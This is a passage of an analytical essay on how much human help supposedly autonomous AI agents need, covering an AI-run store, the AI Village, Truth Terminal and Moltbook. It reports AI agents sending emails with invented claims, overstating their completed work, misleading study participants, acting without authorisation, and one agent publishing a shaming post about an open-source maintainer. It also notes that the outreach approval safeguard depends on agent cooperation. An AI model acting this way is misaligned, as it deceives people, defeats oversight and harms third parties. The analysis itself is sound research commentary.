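Luna predicted at the start that the store would make a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. By mid-August the store had made sales but no profit, and its balance had fallen from $100,000 in March to $61,186. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says the store was "down $62k" after four months. That figure is probably the remaining balance mistaken for the loss, which would be $38,814.

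Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost the whole fall in the balance. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour (an assumed wage) would cost another $27,200 over 17 weeks, before any spending on stock, fittings or the mural. Either sales covered nearly all of these other costs, or Andon Labs pays some of the store's costs from other funds, possibly including the cost of running the model. Without the accounts, readers can't tell from the balance whether the store is close to supporting itself.

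Rent for the three years is $270,000, or 2.7 times the original budget, so from the start the store needed to earn money or receive more. If the balance keeps falling at the same rate, the money will run out around April 2027, with about two years left on the lease. Someone at Andon Labs would then have to top up the account (reprovisioning) or close the shop.

Publicity makes the sales figures less informative too. A commenter on Hacker News argued that the novelty brings in customers, so a proper test would hide that an AI runs the store, perhaps even from the staff. Luna conceded in its post that some people came out of curiosity and that curiosity wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. The store was open when Pirate Wires visited in mid-August, and the balance from that month appears to be the latest published.

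### Are there no human decision-makers?

When it launched the store, Andon Labs made a similar point in support of Petersson's claim of zero human "decision-makers". It said the staff were there "because Luna knew that she needed them", as quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. On this view, hiring people is part of a capable manager's job, so it should count towards Luna's autonomy rather than against it.

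Luna arranges most of the physical work, since it chose its employees and tells them when to work. It is less clear that Luna pays them. The store makes no profit, and Andon Labs guarantees the wages, so the staff would keep their income if Luna ran out of money. An agent with no backer could employ people only for as long as it could pay them, and would need a legal way to hire them.

The claim is wrong about some of the most important decisions. People chose to take the lease, and they choose Luna's model and tools. They also made the final decision on the dismissal, as Andon Labs always intended. The company told the public at launch that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". This protection is sensible, but it requires a person to decide whenever someone's job is at stake. It is also hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor,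 where the company advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage.

The Next Web overstates the human role when it concludes that every consequential decision so far followed a human prompt. Luna's choices of stock, suppliers and staff were consequential, and there is no sign that anyone prompted them individually, apart from the original instruction to open a store.

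Employees also make decisions when their manager doesn't. One who has worked there since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". This is only one employee's account, but if he is right, the staff run parts of the day themselves, and a log of Luna's exchanges with the Board would not include any of that work.

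## The AI Village

Human upkeep of the AI Village is mostly messages, repairs, accounts and approvals, since there is no shop to stock or lease. Its staff publish much more of the record than Andon Labs does, including their messages to the agents, so outsiders have a better chance of counting the human help here than with the shops. The only figure staff have published for that help is a rough estimate.

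### What the operators supply

Agents can install whatever they like on the computers that Sage supplies. Each agent also gets a Google account, a GitHub account and access to a shared GitHub organisation that holds a token for publishing websites. Binksmith says some agents have used the Google accounts that staff created to sign up by themselves for Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that prints merchandise to order.

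Agents can also lose their accounts. In June 2026, staff acknowledged in a message that GitHub had banned some of the agents and said they were working on a solution. By November, at least one agent was keeping its code on GitLab, a competing service. Somebody presumably arranged a move, which would count as reprovisioning, but it is unclear how much of it staff did.

Staff also adapt the scaffold to particular models. Gemini agents have a standing instruction to look up a button's coordinates before clicking it. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it uses Gmail through typed commands, with a script that staff wrote, and sometimes asks other agents to handle tasks that need a screen. To find out whether the scaffold was holding the agents back, staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code. They noticed no major difference over four months. That is fairly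 good evidence that the Village scaffold is adequate, but because people built both scaffolds, it doesn't show how much the agents depend on human-built scaffolding.

Software sends some of the reminders that a manager would otherwise send, such as the current goal, which every prompt includes. Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village eventually needed an automatic nudge for idle agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early, and only repeated nudges got it working again. The automatic nudge counts as one redesign, no matter how many human messages it replaced.

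Before contacting a stranger, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text of the message through a special tool. Staff approve the request if they think the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. Messages to AI agents outside the Village don't need approval.

The rule followed some bad experiences. Tekofsky, who works on the Village, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails while promoting a poverty-benefits screener and a game. Most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens got through, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. Tekofsky says staff responded by changing the agents' guidance. The approval tool followed in April 2026.

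The tool seems to rely on the agents' cooperation. Binksmith says that staff tell the agents to use it and that a refusal prompts the agent not to send the message, but he doesn't mention any technical block on sending it. Claudius, by contrast, initially had no way to pay for anything without a person. A count of approvals in the Village could therefore miss messages that agents sent without asking.

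Staff also decide which agents stay. They retired Grok 4 because it couldn't work out the tools, and o3 after it spent months spreading invented information. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they make the remaining group look more independent because the agents that needed the most help are gone.

### How long the agents have run

The Village's weekday sessions have grown longer since it began. AI Digest's timeline gives dates for the early changes, and AI Village's July 2026 newsletter post, *Saving Gemini*, mentions the move to eight hours.

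| From | Hours each weekday | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 July 2025 | 3 | About 7 |
| 22 October 2025 | 4 | 10, rising to more than 15 by June 2026 |
| By early July 2026 | 8 | 27 by late summer |

Running for "over a year" therefore means much less than a year of active time. AI Digest's page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 2,038 active hours for that agent from 24 April 2025, when it joined, to late November 2026. That equals 85 days of continuous running over 576 days, or about 15% of the time.

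The Village website lists "4 agent hours" for a goal in which 15 agents took part, so "agent hours" there must mean hours that the Village was running. Summed across agents, which is the measure used for comparing deployments, the goal took up to 60 agent-hours. Dividing interventions by the website's figure would give a rate up to 15 times too high.

### Before and after the chat closed

At first, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Binksmith says the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". Viewers helped them when they got stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them.

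Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* gives an example of useful help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors, addressed to an email address it had made up. A viewer had to point out that the address wasn't real, so debugging would not solve the problem. Other viewers got the agents to build an arcade game, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish. It is unclear whether the viewers' messages saved the agents more time than they took up.

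According to Tekofsky, between July and September 2025 staff intervened only to set goals, or when agents seemed to give up or hit insurmountable technical difficulties. Records of individual goals suggest that they did somewhat more. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* covers a goal that began on 18 July, in which the agents had to design tests and then take them. Binksmith told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the "bugs" it kept reporting were its own misclicks. Ten days in, he complained that the agents had spent almost all their time on Google Docs and said he would love to see them "doing stuff".

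Claude Opus 4 immediately began building prototypes, and according to the page, the agents had completed 50 benchmarks by the tenth day after the message. But Tekofsky says that Opus 4 claimed to have done more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Her account is probably more accurate, because the page is an AI-written summary with a warning about possible inaccuracies. One message clearly changed what the agents were doing, but it is less clear how much it improved the results.

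Other corrections had little effect. In September, Binksmith repeatedly told the agents to get on with a debate tournament, but they kept documenting supposed bugs, nearly half of which they couldn't reproduce. Kozobarich describes a day when agents searched for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting and later recorded the incident as a time when they had rightly trusted their own experience.

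The date the chat closed is also uncertain. Binksmith says it was open from April to August 2025. Tekofsky says staff closed it midway through a merchandise sales competition that ran from 26 June to mid-July. She lists the $200 the agents made from merchandise as an achievement with the chat closed, but by her own timeline viewers could still write to the agents for part of the competition. In mid-August, according to the timeline, "a human" found the working link to a form that the agents had failed to share for two days. That person could have been a viewer or a member of staff.

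The agents' later achievements seem more independent. They recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 Substack subscribers in a week. Tekofsky calls results like these "almost fully autonomous", but notes that viewers often served as the audience. During the experiment, staff stepped in to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. This intervention counts as a rescue, and it was clearly in the participants' interest.

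The agents probably needed less help by late 2025. The change in the chat doesn't test this clearly, though, because the models changed too. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined on 18 August. Nobody ran the spring 2025 agents with the chat closed for comparison.

### Two fundraisers

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. In spring 2026, staff gave newer models a similar goal and a similar number of hours, and those models raised about a quarter as much.

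| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510, from 17 donors |
| For | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Approval before contacting strangers | No such tool | Required |
| Twitter following | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Barely 10, for GPT-5.4 |
| Main audience | People | Other AI agents |

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, thinks the agents raised less money in 2026 mainly because people were less excited to follow along. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025. With the chat closed, they could no longer joke with the agents or help them, and an AI fundraiser had lost some of its novelty. She considers the 2026 agents more impressive than the earlier ones because they produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

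Viewers contributed advice and money in 2025, and closing the chat probably reduced both. The advice was a kind of upkeep, while the donations were what the agents were trying to raise, though they may reflect the audience more than the agents' skill. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a sceptical forum post, points out that the agents' own forum post ended with zero upvotes. It also questions how much people gave for other reasons, such as pity. Without answers from the donors, no one can tell how much of the $1,984 was due to the agents' campaign.

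People also helped a good deal in 2026. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another AI-written summary, describes several interventions:

- Binksmith told the agents that the previous year's total was about $2,000. They had been celebrating because they thought it was $232.
- Tekofsky repaired the new approval tool, which had lost all of one day's requests, and urged the agents to be more creative than just posting links.
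- A viewer known as Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person reported broken-off links, objected to a misleading thank-you generator and suggested that the agents make a game.

The summary calls this viewer "a one-person QA department", but Tekofsky introduces the 2026 campaign as a view of the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities". It would be fairer to say that viewers had lost the easiest way to help and at least one found another way.

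The $1,474 difference between the two totals doesn't measure the value of human help, because too much else changed, including how much staff restricted the agents, which increased in 2026. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), a post from the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro, mentions a "strict rule from our human admins" against unsolicited outreach. Kozobarich agrees that outreach was harder for the agents, but she thinks they spent too much effort proving that their donation links were trustworthy and too little reaching donors. The second campaign had less help from viewers and more control by staff, and either could have reduced the total.

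A better comparison may now be possible. In a post written after 26 August 2026, AI Village mentions a side Village of 11 agents that is open to humans, and a main Village of 27. If staff gave both groups the same models, goal and outreach rules, the difference in their results would be a reasonable estimate of what viewers contribute.

### The rate of steering messages

Binksmith's FAQ from June 2026 implies a rough rate, with one to four steering messages in a typical week of 300 agent-hours (15 agents for 20 hours):

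$$\frac{300}{4} = 75 \qquad \frac{300}{1} = 300$$

Staff send the group one steering message per 75 to 300 agent-hours, or one for every 5 to 20 hours that the Village runs. Including the message that launches the week's goal, the total is two to five messages a week, or one per 60 to 150 agent-hours.

None of these figures includes repairs or approvals. Sage hasn't published a count of either, and in a week of heavy outreach there could easily be more approvals than messages. The figures may also omit replies from the helpdesk. Every agent's prompt contains an email address for contacting staff, and the agents in the first fundraiser wrote to it about their file-sharing problems.

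The rate of one message per 75 to 300 agent-hours doesn't measure how often the agents fail, because staff often let them drift on purpose and many failures never lead to a message. GPT-5 and o3 were notorious for working on spreadsheets for weeks instead of their assigned goals. During a week of games in August 2025, o3 spent the whole time looking through its browser history for a spreadsheet, according to the timeline. An operator running a business would have stepped in much sooner.

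Some messages don't reflect any failure by an agent. Binksmith says staff occasionally write because the agents are understandably confused, for example when staff forgot to explain something in the prompt. Each message also goes to the whole group, so it might correct 15 agents or only one.

The rate also depends on the size of the Village. A later copy of AI Village's FAQ gives the running time as eight hours a day, but its paragraph on interventions still says 20 hours a week. Staff evidently updated one figure and not the other, so the current rate is unknown. If they still sent one to four messages a week to 27 agents working 40 hours each, the rate would fall to one message per 270 to 1,080 agent-hours, even if no agent had become more capable.

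### The two rescues of Gemini 2.5 Pro

During the merchandise competition in summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. According to Tekofsky, it was just misclicking. Gemini became convinced it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". Staff fixed its computer and talked to it until it seemed to feel better.

This intervention combined a repair with re-prompting, and it isn't clear which mattered. If misclicks were the only problem, there would have been little to repair. Gemini's notes may have hindered it more than its computer did. It had recorded a series of supposed interface errors, and Tekofsky thinks this led it to expect that the next misclick would also be a bug.

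Within a year, Gemini was in a similar state. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". This time, staff asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reproduces the message Tekofsky sent on 22 June. She made helping Gemini the whole Village's goal for the week, and told the agents how to control its computer remotely when it asked them to. She also asked them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", but she didn't tell them that the adversary was imaginary.

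Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall using Firestarter, a long-abandoned program, and several agents urged it not to. Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all crowding Gemini and suggested they wait. Gemini then conceded that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific", left the firewall alone and concluded that everything worked.

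*Saving Gemini* says all this took nine minutes. The goal page puts Tekofsky's message at 16:00 and the agents' decisive network tests at about 17:04, after which Gemini formally retracted its theory. Nine minutes may be how long Gemini took to concede in conversation, before the tests and the retraction. But the goal page is another AI-written summary, so the transcript is worth checking.

The help was effective but disorganized. Gemini 3.1 Pro started to take over the computer without asking. Later, when Gemini was installing software, several agents typed into the same terminal at once and garbled each other's commands, until Claude Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated agent to stop.

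A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory. Gemini had started to accept the Village's goals again, though it was "no better at" them than before. AI Village reports that Gemini was in a better mood, which can only mean that its messages were less distressed. It still misclicked, and it now blamed bugs instead of an adversary. The November summary on Gemini's page says that the retraction "didn't hold for long", but gives no date.

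### How far the agents maintain one another

The June rescue required work from both staff and agents:

| What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Noticed that Gemini was struggling | Staff |
| Asked the others to help and arranged remote access | Staff |
| Worked out that the adversary was imaginary | Other agents |
| Persuaded Gemini to test the network and leave the firewall alone | Other agents |
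| Retracted the theory | Gemini |

The agents did the harder part, diagnosing the problem and persuading Gemini to accept the diagnosis, which had required people in 2025. But Gemini had been repeating "The watch is unbroken" for weeks in a chat that other agents could read, and neither account mentions an attempt to rescue it before staff asked. The episode is good evidence that agents can correct one another when told to, but weak evidence that they would notice the need and act on it themselves.

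From July 2026, Gemini wrote serial fiction, but its command line was broken, so it pasted the chapters into the chat. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as its publisher for months. It laid out and retitled the chapters, caught continuity errors, and sometimes used remote access to read text from Gemini's screen. The page about Gemini doesn't mention staff requesting this help. Because the help lasted so long and was apparently unprompted, it is a better example of agents keeping one another going than help that staff requested.

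Claude worked around the fault but didn't remove it. An engineer with access to the machine could presumably have repaired or replaced it. Gemini also still needed supervision. During a census of AI agents in November, GPT-6 Astra ordered it several times to stop acting without authorisation. Each time Gemini promised to hold back, then acted on an instruction meant for someone else.

Agents that share a chat can also spread mistakes to one another. Gemini's complaints about broken interfaces once led other agents to doubt their own computers. In 2025, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents believed it was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. The quality of upkeep by other agents therefore depends on their judgement.

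The agents could sometimes re-prompt one another and work around some faults, but they still depended on Sage. Its staff were looking for a solution to the GitHub bans, and it paid the monthly bill.

### Counting interventions in the transcripts

In June 2026, Sage released more than a year of Village records on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Researchers have to apply for access and agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* lists about 233,000 events, 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million computer actions, most with screenshots. It also includes the agents' memories and a dated log of changes to the scaffold. Sage updates the dataset roughly weekly.

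A reader could count interventions as follows:

1. Extract the human messages. The event table has a type called USER_TALK, which presumably marks them, and the chat table names each speaker. Separate staff from viewers, which may be difficult for the open-chat period because Sage left out the viewers' accounts.
2. Extract the PAUSE events and find out who caused each one. GPT-4o had a habit of pausing itself, so they won't all be repairs by staff.
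3. Take redesigns from the change log, which covers prompts, tools, memory, models and the arrival or departure of agents.
4. Search for uses of the outreach tool, and record the approvals, refusals and waiting times.
5. Look for gaps in activity during scheduled hours, which may be unrecorded repairs.
6. Read the hours before each intervention to judge whether it was necessary.
7. Divide by agent-hours calculated from the agents' sessions, not by the "agent hours" on the website.

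The first step should be manageable. If staff have sent two to five messages a week since the end of August 2025, there would be about 130 to 325 by the end of November 2026, which one person could read in a day or two. Step six would take much longer.

The result would still be a minimum. Sage left its internal operational tables and the exact prompts out of the dataset, so a server restart or a small change to an agent's instructions might not appear anywhere. Helpdesk replies may be visible only in a screenshot taken when an agent opened its email. According to the dataset's notes, agents misreport events, and an AI wrote the daily summaries without seeing the computer sessions.

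Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people directed the agents in the AI Village and how often the agents complied. AI Digest's *The AI Village in Numbers*, from September 2025, compares the agents' hours, messages and tone. Tekofsky and her colleagues searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. The Village website counts how often the agents direct one another. Other agents made 450 requests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, and it carried out 88% of them. The same method could be applied to instructions from people. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page now advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for research on the data, which would probably cover the work.

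## Always-on social media agents

An agent that posts on social media needs no shelves, staff or suppliers, so one person can keep it going with little visible effort. Outsiders can read its posts but usually not its instructions, its owner's messages or its server logs, so they often can't tell whether a person wrote a post. In the AI Village, the main difficulty is instead counting the human help.

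### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024. According to Know Your Meme, Andy Ayrey identified himself as its creator about a month later.

A language model wrote the text. The Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the model as the open-source Llama 70B, further trained on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. Know Your Meme identifies it as Claude 3, probably because of those conversations.

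It is less clear how the text reached X. CIP writes that the model had "limited autonomy to post". Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves a Community Note, a correction that X users can attach to a post, from 20 October 2024. Its anonymous author wrote that the bot produced its own content, which its human creator then "curated and posted". The note relies on press reports, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Ayrey. If the note is right, Ayrey approved every post at that time, which gave him a fair amount of influence over the account. Someone who publishes one draft in ten, for example, can give an account a much more consistent personality than the model has by itself. Neither source gives the number of drafts Ayrey rejected.

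The arrangement seems to have loosened by October 2025. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), a BBC article, describes Ayrey's program World Interface, which he says lets the model control a computer, including a web browser and other programs, and exchange messages with other AI systems. The model often posted dozens of times a day, which would be a lot for one person to approve, though not impossible.

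Ayrey also influenced what the model wrote about. The same article credits his "goading" with helping to produce the "Gnosis of Goatse", a text that treats a notorious internet shock image as a divine revelation. A cryptocurrency named after that theme, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), later appeared in response to the account's posts. Truth Terminal promoted it, and Ayrey called it "a community meme generated around my work".

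The money came from people who enjoyed the posts or hoped to profit from them. The investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. The account's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT tokens, passed $832,000 in value as the price rose, according to IQ.wiki. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, which repeats a TechCrunch report from December 2024, values the wallet at about $37.5 million.

The agent did not control that wallet. IQ.wiki quotes a post in which Ayrey wrote that it was "managed by me" and would go to a trust or similar legal entity. He later planned a nonprofit that would spend the money on the agent's stated aims, including reforestation and a line of adult novelty items. Some people have called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, though the model only wrote the posts that attracted millions of dollars, and a person managed the money. The wallet held enough to pay for the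 model's computing many times over, but the agent couldn't have used it to keep itself running while Ayrey held the keys.

### How an OpenClaw agent comes to post

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, the software that the CRUX experiments used, in November 2025. Moltbook, a forum resembling Reddit, opened to OpenClaw agents in late January 2026. To get an agent posting there, the owner had to supply several things:

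1. **A machine:** a home computer or a rented server on which OpenClaw runs.
2. **A model:** either one on the owner's own hardware or paid access to a company's model.
3. **Instructions:** text files that the agent loads whenever it becomes active. One called SOUL.md sets its personality, for example. The agent can edit these files if the owner lets it.
4. **A claimed account:** the owner links the agent's Moltbook account to a person's account on X, using a token and a verification code.

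After that, a timer could prompt the agent. OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026 calls this the heartbeat. The interval was usually 30 minutes, but an hour for some users of Anthropic's models. Each time, the software sent the agent a fixed message with instructions to read and follow a checklist, or to reply with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Moltbook supplied its own instructions, which set a minimum of four hours between visits and suggested topics such as something the agent had helped its "human" with that day.

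OpenClaw delivered the wake-up message to the model as if the user had typed it, but hid it from the chat history in its control panel, so an owner scrolling back could see an agent that seemed to have spoken unprompted. The owner could also trigger an immediate wake-up with any message, and the resulting post would look the same to readers as a scheduled one.

The timer replaces a person's prompts, but someone still has to pay for each wake-up. OpenClaw estimates that a wake-up with the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens. At 48 wake-ups a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens. Starting each wake-up in a fresh session cuts the daily total to between 96,000 and 240,000.

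Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, show how much an owner can shape an agent's posts without prompting each one. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each about 400 times, or roughly every 25 minutes. When they changed only the personality file, the average post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one designed to explain things. Changing only the model had a smaller effect, with averages from 92 to 216 words.

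Because the personality files were setup, a count of upkeep would miss this influence entirely.

### Who stood behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook's agents soon seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and denouncing humanity. The site advertised 1.5 million of them. On 31 January, the security company Wiz found that it could read and change the site's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in a loop, or publish a post under an agent's name with a simple web request and no model involved. The database contained the keys to every agent's account, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Wiz edited existing posts as a test. Moltbook had closed the holes by the early hours of 1 February.

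These findings prove that people could post as agents, but not how often they did. The 88-to-1 ratio counts all registered agents, most of which seem never to have posted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected every public post from the site's first two weeks and found 55,932 agent accounts that had posted or commented and 18,651 owner accounts, or about three active agents per owner. Some people may have had more than one owner account, because 31% of these were X accounts with no followers, which Li suspects people created just for Moltbook.

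One owner with 88 agents could be writing all of their posts or none of them. Researchers have mostly tried to find out which by looking at when the posts appeared.

### Sorting posts by their timing

Li's method starts from the heartbeat. An agent that posts on a schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it should leave uneven ones. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

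$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Li excluded comments, because agents can reply immediately when someone mentions them, and gaps of less than a second, which are probably duplicates. An author also needed at least five posts. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had that many, and the results for them were as follows:

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classified authors |
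|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The last figure is a share of authors, not activity. It covers only the 5,387 authors who posted often enough to classify, just under 10% of everyone who posted or commented. "Human-influenced" also includes an owner who told a real agent to post something. One later account of Moltbook wrongly cites the figure as an estimate that 54% of activity came from humans masquerading as bots.

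### How the measure misclassifies agents

Uneven gaps have many causes besides human prompting. The heartbeat wakes an agent, but the agent may decide that it has nothing to say. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The CoV of its gaps is then

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on half of them scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even if nobody has touched it since launch. Night-time gaps also raise the score. An agent that posts at 8am, noon, 4pm and 8pm, then stops overnight because its owner has set active hours or closed a laptop, scores 0.58.

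Long interruptions matter more. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in the middle of Li's two weeks. Li describes removing very short gaps from the calculation but doesn't mention removing this one. If the outage stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours whenever the site was up would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44. Its average gap would be 4.5 hours and the standard deviation 4.6, for a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.02, which would put it in Li's human-influenced group.

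Li's other results fit this explanation. When Li recalculated the measure over shorter windows, both after the site had returned, the autonomous share was 47.9% for 3–6 February and 39.3% for 7–10 February. Li attributes some of the difference to the short windows, which can make an irregular author look regular. That is probably part of the reason, but the headline figure of 15.3% clearly depends a lot on the period chosen.

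The measure can also mistake a person's posts for autonomous ones, because a person can write posts and leave a script to publish them every two hours. The accounts in Li's autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but Moltbook's instructions allow only six visits a day. Either these accounts posted more than once per visit, which would usually make the gaps between posts uneven, or they followed another schedule. Some may have been simple posting scripts.

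In the first part of Li's study, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li takes this as evidence that one person was running a bot farm, although the comments were more varied than usual, which fits that theory less well. Whoever was responsible, the accounts are a clear example of automation under human direction.

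Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a human. Lewis (2026) claims in *Autoreflection* that three Moltbook agents have machine signatures that rule out a human operating them directly. This result is stronger but covers far fewer agents, and an owner could still have written them detailed instructions.

Other studies also find automation but do not establish who directed it. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 52% of first comments on Moltbook posts arrived within a minute, too fast for a person to read the post and write a reply. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The paper treats this as a sign of automation but does not claim that all the accounts it studied were non-human.

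Li acknowledges having no posts whose origin was known for certain. A good first test would be to apply Li's measure to posts from the 13 agents that Wilson and colleagues ran. Those agents' schedule is on record, so the test would show how often the measure misclassifies automatic agents as human-influenced.

### The outage as a natural experiment

Li mainly uses the outage to check the method. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the agents with attentive human operators returned first, as the method predicts.

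This check is much weaker than it looks. An author who posted both before the outage and just after it has a gap of nearly two days in their record, which alone could push them into the irregular group. The early returners would then look irregular whether or not a person was prompting them. The comparison figure is also uncertain, since Li elsewhere gives the overall share of irregular authors as 54.8%. Li also writes that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed *before* human operators re-engaged, which contradicts the main claim.

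Even the dates of the outage are unreliable. The start and end times in Li's methods are almost 68 hours apart. They would fit a 44-hour outage if it began on 1 February, as Li's introduction says, instead of 31 January. But Li also counts 101 comments from the four bot-farm accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline with either start date. Li did the study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

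The outage is better evidence about upkeep. Thousands of agents lost access at once, and according to Li, none could post again until its owner renewed its token. This large-scale reprovisioning was needed because the platform failed, not the agents. Of the 629 authors that Li first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study. Li suggests that they were experiments that their owners had abandoned. Some may have been working well until their tokens stopped working and nobody renewed them.

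### Tracing the viral posts

Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines, by finding the first post or comment containing certain keywords and checking its author's timing.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in its share of posts after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
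| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li's table shows that none of the themes began with an author whose timing was clearly automatic, but the method didn't connect any of them to a particular person. This supports a more modest claim than Li's conclusion in the abstract that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

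The verdicts are based partly on the declines after the outage, which Li interprets as a sign that a theme needed continued human effort. But "my human" declined more than three of the four "probably human" themes, and Li attributes that decline to Moltbook's instructions. All six themes declined, perhaps because the first week's excitement had passed.

The keyword search is also crude. The first "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an agent, but by 2026 language models could easily write such posts. Li also takes the absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post, which offered 63 remaining "Prophet" seats, as a sign that a human wrote it. Truth Terminal's output suggests that models can invent absurd religions, at least with some prodding.

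Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that they either led back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. A link to a marketing account is a much more direct reason to suspect that a person was behind a post than uneven timing is.

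### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

By mid-February, it was reasonable to suspect that a person was behind any striking post from an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* describes Moltbook as full of "clearly human activity" and calls the author of another viral post an "alleged" AI agent. The operator behind that post eventually came forward, which makes it a good test of the suspicion.

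An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library that volunteers maintain (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it under the project's policy on AI-generated code. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that named him and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Larson (2026) notes in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the agent was at most four days old, judging by its website.

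Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. With a reader's help, he reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have done this by hand. But he points out on The Shamblog that somebody could still have started the session with instructions to hit back at anyone who got in the way. One short message would have been enough, and it would not have affected the timing of the agent's activity.

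The operator then wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. They had told it to set its own timed reminders to find projects, fix bugs and answer comments, and to keep a blog so that they could follow its work without getting messages.

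By this account, the operator's day-to-day upkeep was a few short messages:

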